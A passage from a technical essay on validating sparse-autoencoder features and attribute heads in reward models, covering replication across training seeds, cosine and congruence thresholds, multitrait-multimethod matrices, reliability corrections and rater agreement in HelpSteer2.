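The shift is a bigger problem for someone who studies features. Suppose some direction in the hidden state carries information only about the prompt, such as whether it is a medical question. Both responses have the same value along that direction, so it cancels in h_chosen − h_rejected, and training the reward head never moves w along it. If the other layers are frozen, the weight on "medical question" keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay. A latent for medical questions may then have a large product w·dᵢ and rank near the top of a list of features the model rewards, even though annotators' choices had no effect on that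 product.

c(x) also cancels when we compare a feature's contribution across responses to one prompt. But it can distort comparisons of average rewards across topics or languages, unless something other than preferences puts the rewards on a common scale. ArmoRM's attribute heads have a common scale because the ratings behind them use a fixed one. Skywork-Reward doesn't, so a higher average score on medical prompts than on cooking prompts is no evidence that it rates the medical answers as better.

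## Replication studies: whether retraining finds the same features

A number called the random seed determines an SAE's random initial weights. Suppose one SAE trained on a reward model's hidden states learns a latent that responds to honest admissions of uncertainty, but a second SAE trained on the same hidden states with a different seed learns no similar latent. The first SAE's latent may then depend more on the seed than on the reward model.

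This makes the latent a weak candidate for a measure of honesty, though it does not rule it out. A researcher could save the first SAE and keep using its latent, just as a psychologist can use the same questionnaire for decades. But other researchers who train their own SAE will have nothing to check the label against, and there is little reason to think that the latent is a unit the model itself uses. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls consistency across runs a prerequisite for the scientific use of SAE features. It adds the practical reason that researchers have to interpret and label everything again after each run if the features change.

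Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary language models, not reward models.

### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,400 in another. Researchers look for counterparts by comparing directions, usually with the cosine similarity:

cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (|d| |d′|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Many studies count 0.7 as a match, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

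Some researchers pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner and maximizes total similarity. The matching method makes little difference in practice, but the choice of which directions to compare matters more. Each latent has a direction dᵢ that it adds to the reconstruction and an encoder direction that determines when it activates. The stricter studies require both to match.

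A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. The best match among thousands of latents will be higher than that, so as a control, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. This preserves the angles within the dictionary but destroys any real correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7.

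### How many latents come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this measure, 30 per cent of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

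Many of the missing latents looked meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and activated on fragments of longer words. A latent with a convincing label therefore may not reappear after retraining.

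Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. The SAE that Zhang and colleagues built into a reward model has a large dictionary and many latents active at once. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93 per cent of latents matched across five runs of an SAE with only 15 latents.

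Changing the size of the dictionary also changes what the latents stand for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, and the researchers could swap the overlapping latents instead.

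Some of the overlapping latents were finer divisions of a latent in the smaller SAE, but others combined several. Leask and colleagues attribute these combinations to the pressure towards sparsity, which can favour one "blue square" latent over separate latents for the colour and the shape. They also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents, and it split an "Einstein" latent into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts.

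A "helpfulness" latent could change in the same ways. In a larger dictionary, it might split into helpfulness about code and helpfulness about health, or merge with courtesy. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That is reasonable advice for an engineer, but a researcher who wants to measure helpfulness can't determine the right size from the data.

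Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK SAEs, a common type that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. However, an average of 0.80 could include many poor matches. For example, if 60 per cent of latents matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.55, the average would be about 0.80.

They also adapt a theorem under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same directions, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly and the data are varied enough. The theorem uses a set of k · C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active on each input, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, that number has more than 360 digits. Smaller samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

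### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The largest study of this kind is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the hidden states at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. All 96 saw the same data in the same order. Taking one SAE as the reference, they estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

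p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The mean was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

These figures look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used an easier test that compared only the decoder directions. Their dictionary was also smaller. The choice of test can make a large difference. In Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs, just under 10 per cent of latents passed a decoder-only test and under 2 per cent passed the strict one.

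Stable and unstable latents also differed in content. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammar, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable latents. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

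The researchers switched off random sets of stable and unstable latents to see how much each group mattered. They switched off four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Even so, switching off stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable latents could still matter in a reward model, because a reward head can put a large weight on a direction that contributes little to the reconstruction. This experiment had no reward head, so it didn't test that possibility.

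A further control supports using stability alongside automatic labels. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still produced latents whose descriptions scored well, but very few of those latents were stable.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents were noise. They took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of another SAE's unstable latents lay within them. The share was nearly as large as the share that lay within the second SAE's own main directions. Individual latents changed from run to run, but together they spanned largely the same subspace.

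This resembles rotational indeterminacy, in which the data determine the space the factors span but not the axes within it. Sparsity normally helps fix an SAE's axes, but it can fail to when many concepts share a few dimensions. The researchers built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 directions spread through the whole space and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. Two well-chosen latents are enough to reach any point in a plane, so many different sets of latents can describe it about equally sparsely.

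The artificial example shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the mechanism produces all of those in GPT-2. The region in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59 per cent of a direction's squared length.

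If the same thing happens in a reward model, explanations of its scores will be more reliable for groups of latents than for single latents. Suppose two SAEs trained with different seeds reconstruct the same part of a hidden state with different groups of latents. The sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over the group is the same in both, because it equals the dot product of w and the reconstructed part. How that sum divides among the latents depends on the seed. A researcher could then say with some confidence how much the group adds to the reward, but not that a particular "hedging" latent within it adds 0.2.

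### Attempts at repair

Some types of SAE are more stable than others, but the more stable types usually reconstruct the hidden states less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues compared four types on GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity. Explained variance measures reconstruction as the share of the variation in the hidden states that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
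|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned activation threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found TopK much better at recovering the true directions in artificial data, but they had set its dictionary size and k to the correct values, which nobody knows for a real model.

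One way to get more stable features is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed the hidden states about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less stable during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

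Jedryszek and Crook instead penalised large weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of strictly matched latents among those still in use rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty killed about 90 per cent of the latents, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384 at the setting they studied most closely. The number of matched latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes simply from having a smaller dictionary.

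Finding the same directions after retraining does not guarantee the same activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs can have identical directions and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different latents on the same input. For a reward model, this would mean that one dictionary could give two different explanations of the same score.

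A modified TopK design allows negative activations, adds a penalty that pushes latents active together towards perpendicular directions, and uses an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On the simpler of two artificial datasets, these changes raised the average cosine between matched latents from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap in active latents (those active in both SAEs as a share of those active in either) from 0.11 to 0.997.

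The full method nearly solved the problem in artificial data, but on Pythia-160M, a small language model, it did slightly worse than the ordinary TopK SAE, with an overlap of 0.38 against 0.40. Allowing negative activations without the other two changes gave the highest overlap, 0.63. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full method's failure to the training process, since its reconstructions were the best of all.

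When a fix appears to make features more stable across runs, researchers also have to check whether the runs simply started from the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of the archetypal SAE to shared initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so some of the similarity between those SAEs may come from the seed.

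Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single SAE which latents are stable across training runs. They computed six statistics for each latent, including how often it activates and how close it lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. On Pythia-70M, a classifier using these statistics ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when it used activation frequency alone. It worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they recalibrated it. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out latents that reappeared in only some of the runs.

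Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor of stability. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. A latent in a crowded region could have a match within 46 degrees that is not a true counterpart, so they also compared activations. Matched latents responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

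### Is a cosine of 0.7 enough?

Factor analysts have compared factors from different samples for decades, usually with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of questionnaire item i on the two factors, the coefficient is

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is cosine similarity under another name, but factor analysts set much higher standards for a match. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) lists proposed cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95 and reports general agreement that anything below 0.80 means the factors differ. The 0.95 figure comes from a study that compared the coefficient with experts' judgements of whether two factors were the same.

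Congruence between questionnaire factors and cosine similarity between SAE latents are not directly comparable. A questionnaire may have only ten items, and two random directions in ten dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.26. Loadings also tend to be positive, which raises the coefficient further. Lovik and colleagues cite a list of positive loadings that scored at least 0.67 against every reordering of itself. Analysts also often rotate one set of factors to fit the other before comparing them. So a congruence of 0.7 between factors from a short questionnaire is weak evidence that they are related, while a cosine of 0.7 between two SAE latents is strong evidence.

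However, the experts behind the 0.95 figure were judging equality, not just relatedness. The closest SAE equivalent to their study is a small exercise in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024). A researcher looked at pairs of latents with their automatic descriptions, judged whether they meant the same thing, and also settled on about 0.95, but for the correlation between activations rather than the cosine between directions.

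Examples from other studies suggest that meaning can change substantially between latents with moderate cosine similarity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one matched pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was for medical topics and the other for mathematical expressions and code. Leask and colleagues set the threshold as low as 0.4 for their Gemma Scope SAEs. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose show a pair with a similarity of 0.75 in which both latents respond to percentage signs.

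For a reward feature, the gap between 0.7 and 0.95 has a concrete meaning. Take a latent with w·d = 0.3, and let w and both directions have length 1. For a match d′ with cosine c, the product w·d′ must lie between

0.3c − √(1 − c²) · √(1 − 0.3²) and 0.3c + √(1 − c²) · √(1 − 0.3²)

At c = 0.7 this range runs from −0.47 to 0.89, so the reward head could penalise the "same" feature in the second SAE. At c = 0.95 it runs from −0.01 to 0.58. If the difference between the two directions is unrelated to w, w·d′ will be near 0.3c, which is harmless. Anyone with both SAEs can compute w·d and w·d′, and should compare them before saying that the reward for a feature has replicated.

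A very strict cut-off can also reject correct matches. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping samples from one large personality survey and matched the five factors across them. The congruence of correct matches went as low as 0.47, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have rejected many of them.

### Replication in reward models

No published study seems to have retrained an SAE on a reward model with different seeds and compared the latents. The SAE-based reward model of Zhang and colleagues would be a natural place to start, as would *SAFER* (2025), which uses an SAE to identify safety-related latents in a reward model and then uses them to corrupt or clean up the reward model's training data. For now, the best estimates of how often such latents reappear come from ordinary language models, and they range from under 2 per cent to over 90 per cent depending on the SAE and the test.

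Researchers have retrained reward models themselves, but they compared the models' scores rather than their features. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained separately on one frozen Gemma model. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which is a standard deviation of over 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 2 points has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Some of this variation may be harmless, because heads that differ only in the prompt-only term c(x) rank the responses to each prompt identically.

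*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more. A "helpfulness" feature might therefore reappear when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed, but not when they switch to a separately pretrained reward model. The second case is harder to test because separately pretrained models have unrelated axes in their hidden states, so the cosine between their feature directions is meaningless. Researchers would have to compare the features' activations on the same responses instead.

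Even perfect replication would not show what a feature measures. ArmoRM's attribute heads are fit by regression, which normally has a single best solution when there are more ratings than weights. Refitting the heads on the same ratings would therefore reproduce them almost exactly, along with the strong correlation with verbosity that Wang and colleagues had to correct.

Nuisance features may even replicate more reliably than the concepts humans intend. In the GPT-2 study, stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. Length and formatting vary in almost every set of responses, whereas a particular kind of dishonesty may be rare, so an SAE could easily find bullet points in every run and that kind of dishonesty in only a few.

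## Correlational studies: agreement with measures of the same concept and separation from others

A feature that reappears in every run may still measure the wrong concept, so researchers also compare it with other measures. A helpfulness probe should correlate with people's ratings of helpfulness (convergent validity) and much less with measures of honesty or length (discriminant validity).

Convergent validity alone is easy to get. Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so almost any two measures of response quality will correlate.

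### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check agreement and separation together. A researcher picks several concepts (traits) and several methods, measures every concept with every method, and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher uses several methods because a score depends partly on the method used to obtain it, an effect psychologists call method variance. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" will score high on both anxiety and depression questionnaires, so the two scores will correlate even if anxiety and depression are unrelated.

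The matrix below is invented. It covers helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, each measured on the same responses by a human rating, a linear probe and an SAE latent. The column numbers refer to the measures in the rows, and the diagonal shows each measure's reliability.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Helpfulness, rating | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
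| 2 Honesty, rating | 0.35 | (0.76) | | | | | | | |
| 3 Verbosity, rating | 0.18 | −0.06 | (0.82) | | | | | | |
| 4 Helpfulness, probe | **0.55** | 0.21 | 0.11 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| 5 Honesty, probe | 0.22 | **0.51** | −0.05 | 0.70 | (0.92) | | | | |
| 6 Verbosity, probe | 0.14 | −0.07 | **0.72** | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.90) | | | |
| 7 Helpfulness, latent | **0.50** | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.09 | (0.70) | | |
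| 8 Honesty, latent | 0.18 | **0.43** | −0.05 | 0.12 | **0.30** | −0.04 | 0.20 | (0.65) | |
| 9 Verbosity, latent | 0.14 | −0.06 | **0.68** | 0.09 | −0.05 | **0.60** | 0.14 | 0.02 | (0.80) |

Bold type marks correlations between two measures of the same concept (the 0.34 between the helpfulness probe and the helpfulness latent belongs with them). Campbell and Fiske had four criteria:

- Two measures of the same concept by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
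- That correlation should be higher than either measure's correlations with other concepts measured by the other method.
- It should also be higher than either measure's correlations with other concepts measured by its own method.
- The concepts should relate to one another in much the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The helpfulness probe fails the third criterion because it correlates more strongly with the honesty probe (0.70) than with human ratings of helpfulness (0.55). It shares 49 per cent of its variance with the honesty probe and only 30 per cent with the human ratings. Without the comparison between the two probes, a researcher would report that the helpfulness probe works, because its correlation with human ratings is respectable and far above the correlations of 0.11 to 0.22 between measures that differ in both concept and method.

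Helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.35 in the human ratings and 0.20 in the SAE latents, much less than in the probes. Helpful answers may tend to be honest, but something about the probes is adding to the correlation. For example, both probes may have been trained on labels from one language model that scores polished prose highly, although the matrix cannot identify the cause. All three correlations among the probes are well above the corresponding ones among the ratings, which fits a single shared influence.

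The helpfulness latent agrees slightly less with the human ratings than the probe does, at 0.50, but it passes the comparison with other concepts because its correlations with the honesty and verbosity latents are only 0.20 and 0.14. Anyone choosing between the two by agreement with humans alone would pick the probe, which is also the most reliable of the nine measures.

The design only works if each method measures more than one concept. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models, but its table pairs each trait with its own methods. For example, paraphrased prompts measure instability, and prompts on contested questions measure coverage of opposing views. This makes it impossible to compute the correlation that revealed the problem with the helpfulness probe.

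### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so two measures of the same concept can disagree simply because both are noisy. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904. Treat each score as a true part plus an error that is unrelated to everything else. The errors add nothing to the covariance of two scores x and y, but they do add to each score's variance. The reliability rₓₓ is the share of x's variance that comes from the true part, so the correlation between the true parts is

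corrected r = rₓᵧ / √(rₓₓ · rᵧᵧ)

Suppose a probe and a set of human ratings correlate 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.75. Dividing 0.60 by the square root of 0.70 × 0.75, which is 0.72, gives a corrected correlation of 0.83. Much of their disagreement was therefore noise, which supports their validity if both are supposed to measure helpfulness but counts against it if one is supposed to measure helpfulness and the other honesty. The correction always moves a correlation away from zero, so a researcher who applies it to claims of agreement should apply it to claims of separation too. In the invented matrix, it raises 0.55 to 0.62 and 0.70 to 0.76, so the helpfulness probe still fails.

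Choosing the reliabilities is the difficult part. The relevant reliability is usually how well the scores repeat when somebody retrains the probe on a new sample or collects ratings from new people.

Reliability also depends on the responses being scored. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so knew the correct verdict on every item. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, although the model got 4.7 per cent of the items wrong. The coefficient mostly reflected the answers and the checklists. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7 per cent, it rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality.

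A reliability estimated from one set of responses therefore cannot be used to correct a correlation from another. Zhu also found a problem that is harder to avoid. The model's errors clustered, which raised the coefficient to 0.52 from the roughly 0.47 expected if they had been independent. A bias that a judge repeats counts as reliability, so Spearman's formula does not remove it.

### What human raters can tell apart

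A reward head learns from ratings, so it matters whether the raters distinguished the concepts. The best public evidence comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 21,362 responses to English prompts. At least three of about 1,000 US-based annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, whereas its predecessor, HelpSteer, had one rater per response.

The agreement figures below are weighted kappas. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

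| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement at first, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

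The final agreement figures are probably higher than a fresh group of raters would reach. Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions, but Wang, Dong and colleagues also recruited up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed most. They removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings of a response were more than two points apart. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations.

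The raters separated verbosity from helpfulness very well but hardly separated correctness from helpfulness at all. If we treat the kappas as reliabilities, which is roughly right for this version of kappa, Spearman's formula gives a corrected correlation between correctness and helpfulness of 0.943 / √(0.791 × 0.793) = 1.19, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Those kappas describe single raters. Averaging three raters would raise the reliabilities to about 0.92 and lower the corrected correlation to 1.03.

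No correlation can exceed 1, so some assumption must be wrong, most likely the assumption that the errors are independent. The same person rated both attributes of a response, so an annotator who missed a factual mistake would have scored it too high on both correctness and helpfulness. A good overall impression could also raise both scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Wang, Dong and colleagues offer an explanation for the high correlation that does not involve rating errors. Nearly all the responses were coherent, so whether an answer helped depended mainly on its factual accuracy. Both explanations could be true. Having different people rate the two attributes would help to tell them apart, because the raters' mistakes would be less likely to coincide.

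### What this means for reward heads

A head cannot be expected to separate what its raters did not. For heads fitted by ordinary regression on a frozen model, like ArmoRM's, one can say exactly why. Regression weights are linear in the labels, so for two attributes rated on the same responses

w_helpfulness − w_correctness = the weights that best predict (helpfulness rating − correctness rating)

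The two heads differ only because the helpfulness and correctness ratings differ. If both sets of ratings are rescaled to a variance of 1, their correlation of 0.943 gives the difference between them a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.943) = 0.11. Noise alone would contribute about 0.16 if the raters' errors were independent. A head can therefore learn almost nothing from the difference, and one fitted to the correctness ratings would be close to a second helpfulness head.

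ArmoRM's own heads for these attributes use ratings from the original HelpSteer, where the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was lower, at 0.85. That leaves more difference between the two for the heads to learn. But each response had only one rater, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how much of that difference is noise.

Ratings that separate two concepts don't guarantee that the trained heads will separate them either. HelpSteer's raters kept verbosity fairly distinct from helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.26, yet Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads correlated strongly with its verbosity head. They tested the heads on responses from a different dataset, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a head can only output the part of a rating that it can predict from the hidden state, and an answer's length may be much easier to predict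 than its accuracy.

Some correlation between heads is legitimate. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) builds a positive correlation between attribute scores and overall preference into its theory, which is reasonable because people presumably prefer more correct and more coherent answers. But it is a mistake to assume that scores measure separate things because they have different names. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that five criteria meant to be distinct correlated at 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts at consulting tasks, and concluded that they probably reflect two or three underlying factors.

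No published study seems to have built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for ArmoRM's 19 heads. Nadaf's library can extract the heads' directions and classify each pair by cosine similarity, as aligned above 0.5 and roughly perpendicular between −0.2 and 0.2. This is quick, but it does not replace correlating the scores, because heads with perpendicular directions can still rank real responses almost identically if the hidden states vary mostly in a direction that both heads reward. For example, two heads might have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two uncorrelated entries of the hidden state, with variances of 9 and 1. Their directions are perpendicular, but their scores have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and a variance of 10 each, so they correlate at 0.8.

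### Probing reward models for six attributes

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested attributes separately in a wide range of reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, freezes a reward model and fits a linear probe for each of six attributes to the model's final hidden state. The harmlessness labels come from a safety dataset, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from the original HelpSteer. The probe chooses between two labels in the easy version and among three in the hard version.

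A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6 per cent on the easy version. The baseline, which used the same Llama model and was also trained as a reward model on preference data, scored 75.2 per cent. No reward model ranked near the top on all six attributes.

Accuracies like these need to be compared with a baseline. Five of the reward models in the main results scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity, and two very different ones scored exactly 54.5 per cent on harmlessness. Identical scores would be unsurprising if some probes had learned only to give the most common label every time, which can produce high accuracy without any information about the attribute.

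Huo and colleagues also tested whether the probes' accuracy predicts a reward model's effect on a language model trained with it. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs, and then used each one to train the same language model with RLHF. For every attribute, the probe's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained language model beat the original on that attribute. The correlations remained strong when human judges replaced GPT-4 on a sample of 200 prompts for three of the attributes. The average MRMBench score had a correlation of 0.89 with an overall win rate, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench.

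This is useful evidence of agreement because the two methods are different: one uses hidden states and the other is based on text written by a newly trained model. But ten reward models are few, and a correlation of 0.8 from ten cases has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The six correlations also cover only half of what Campbell and Fiske asked for, because each compares two measures of the same attribute. The other half would be to show that accuracy on harmlessness predicts harmless behaviour better than it predicts, say, coherent writing. The reward models differed mainly in how much data they had trained on, and more data could well improve every attribute at once. Accuracy on any attribute would then predict success on any other.

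### When the labels are certain

Human ratings make it hard to tell whether the model or the raters have confused two concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided raters by writing a grammar that generates English sentences with a chosen voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject domain, so every label was correct by construction. They could also control how often two properties occurred together, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. They then used about 380,000 sentences to train probes and several types of SAE on hidden states from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which are ordinary language models rather than reward models.

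Their first metric is the mean correlation coefficient. For each property, such as positive sentiment, they found the latent whose activation correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations. Probes scored considerably higher than SAEs, which supports using a probe when one already knows which concept to look for. The probes' score held steady until the correlation between the two properties in the training data reached about 0.5, then fell, but it stayed above the SAEs' scores until that correlation reached about 0.9. The score of one kind of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, held steady throughout.

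HelpSteer2's ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94. Mueller and colleagues found that the probes had already lost their advantage at that level of correlation, even with perfect labels.

A second group of metrics separates the ways a set of latents can go wrong. Let pᵢⱼ be latent i's importance for predicting concept j, as a share of its importance for all the concepts. Its disentanglement is

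Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. A latent that helps to predict only one concept scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With two concepts, a split of 90 to 10 already brings the score down to 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction, and is high when a single latent carries a whole concept. Informativeness and explicitness measure how accurately, and how easily, a classifier can recover a concept from all the latents together.

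Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and low on completeness. Most latents responded to one concept, but capturing a concept fully generally took about ten latents. A researcher who finds one latent that responds only to honesty may therefore have found a tenth of what the model represents about honesty, an example of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

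Mueller and colleagues expected from the high disentanglement scores that changing a latent would change only its own concept. To test this, they set the best latent for each concept to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They defined selectivity as the effect on the latent's own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 depending on the SAE and the model, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. Many small effects can produce a low score because the sum covers many concepts, but selectivity was still far below what the researchers expected from the correlations.

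When the researchers changed two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so the latents did not interfere with one another. Each latent moved several concepts by itself. The setting was artificial, with four concepts and simple sentences, and should be easier than real preference data. These results are strong evidence against inferring what a latent does from what it correlates with.

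### Asking a model and probing it

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured well-being, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured each concept with two methods, so the study works as a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. One method was a linear probe, and the other was to ask the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns, and the researchers applied both methods at every turn.

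The two methods hardly agreed. When the researchers read the probe from the model's latest reply, before asking anything, a rise of one standard deviation in the probe score went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating of the same concept. When they read it after the question, just before the model answered, the rise in the rating was 0.09 to 0.33.

Even these weak associations were not specific to the matching concept. A rating was more strongly associated with its own concept's probe than with any of the other three in 9 of 32 cases, where chance would give 8, although a more sensitive test found a slight preference for the right probe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ratings of well-being had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest but only 0.10 with the probe for well-being. The ratings of different concepts also correlated with one another,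 at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores did not. This pattern is consistent with method variance, because a model that gave a high number to one question tended to give high numbers to the others. A model's ratings of itself were also associated with its ratings of the user, at 0.27 to 0.38.

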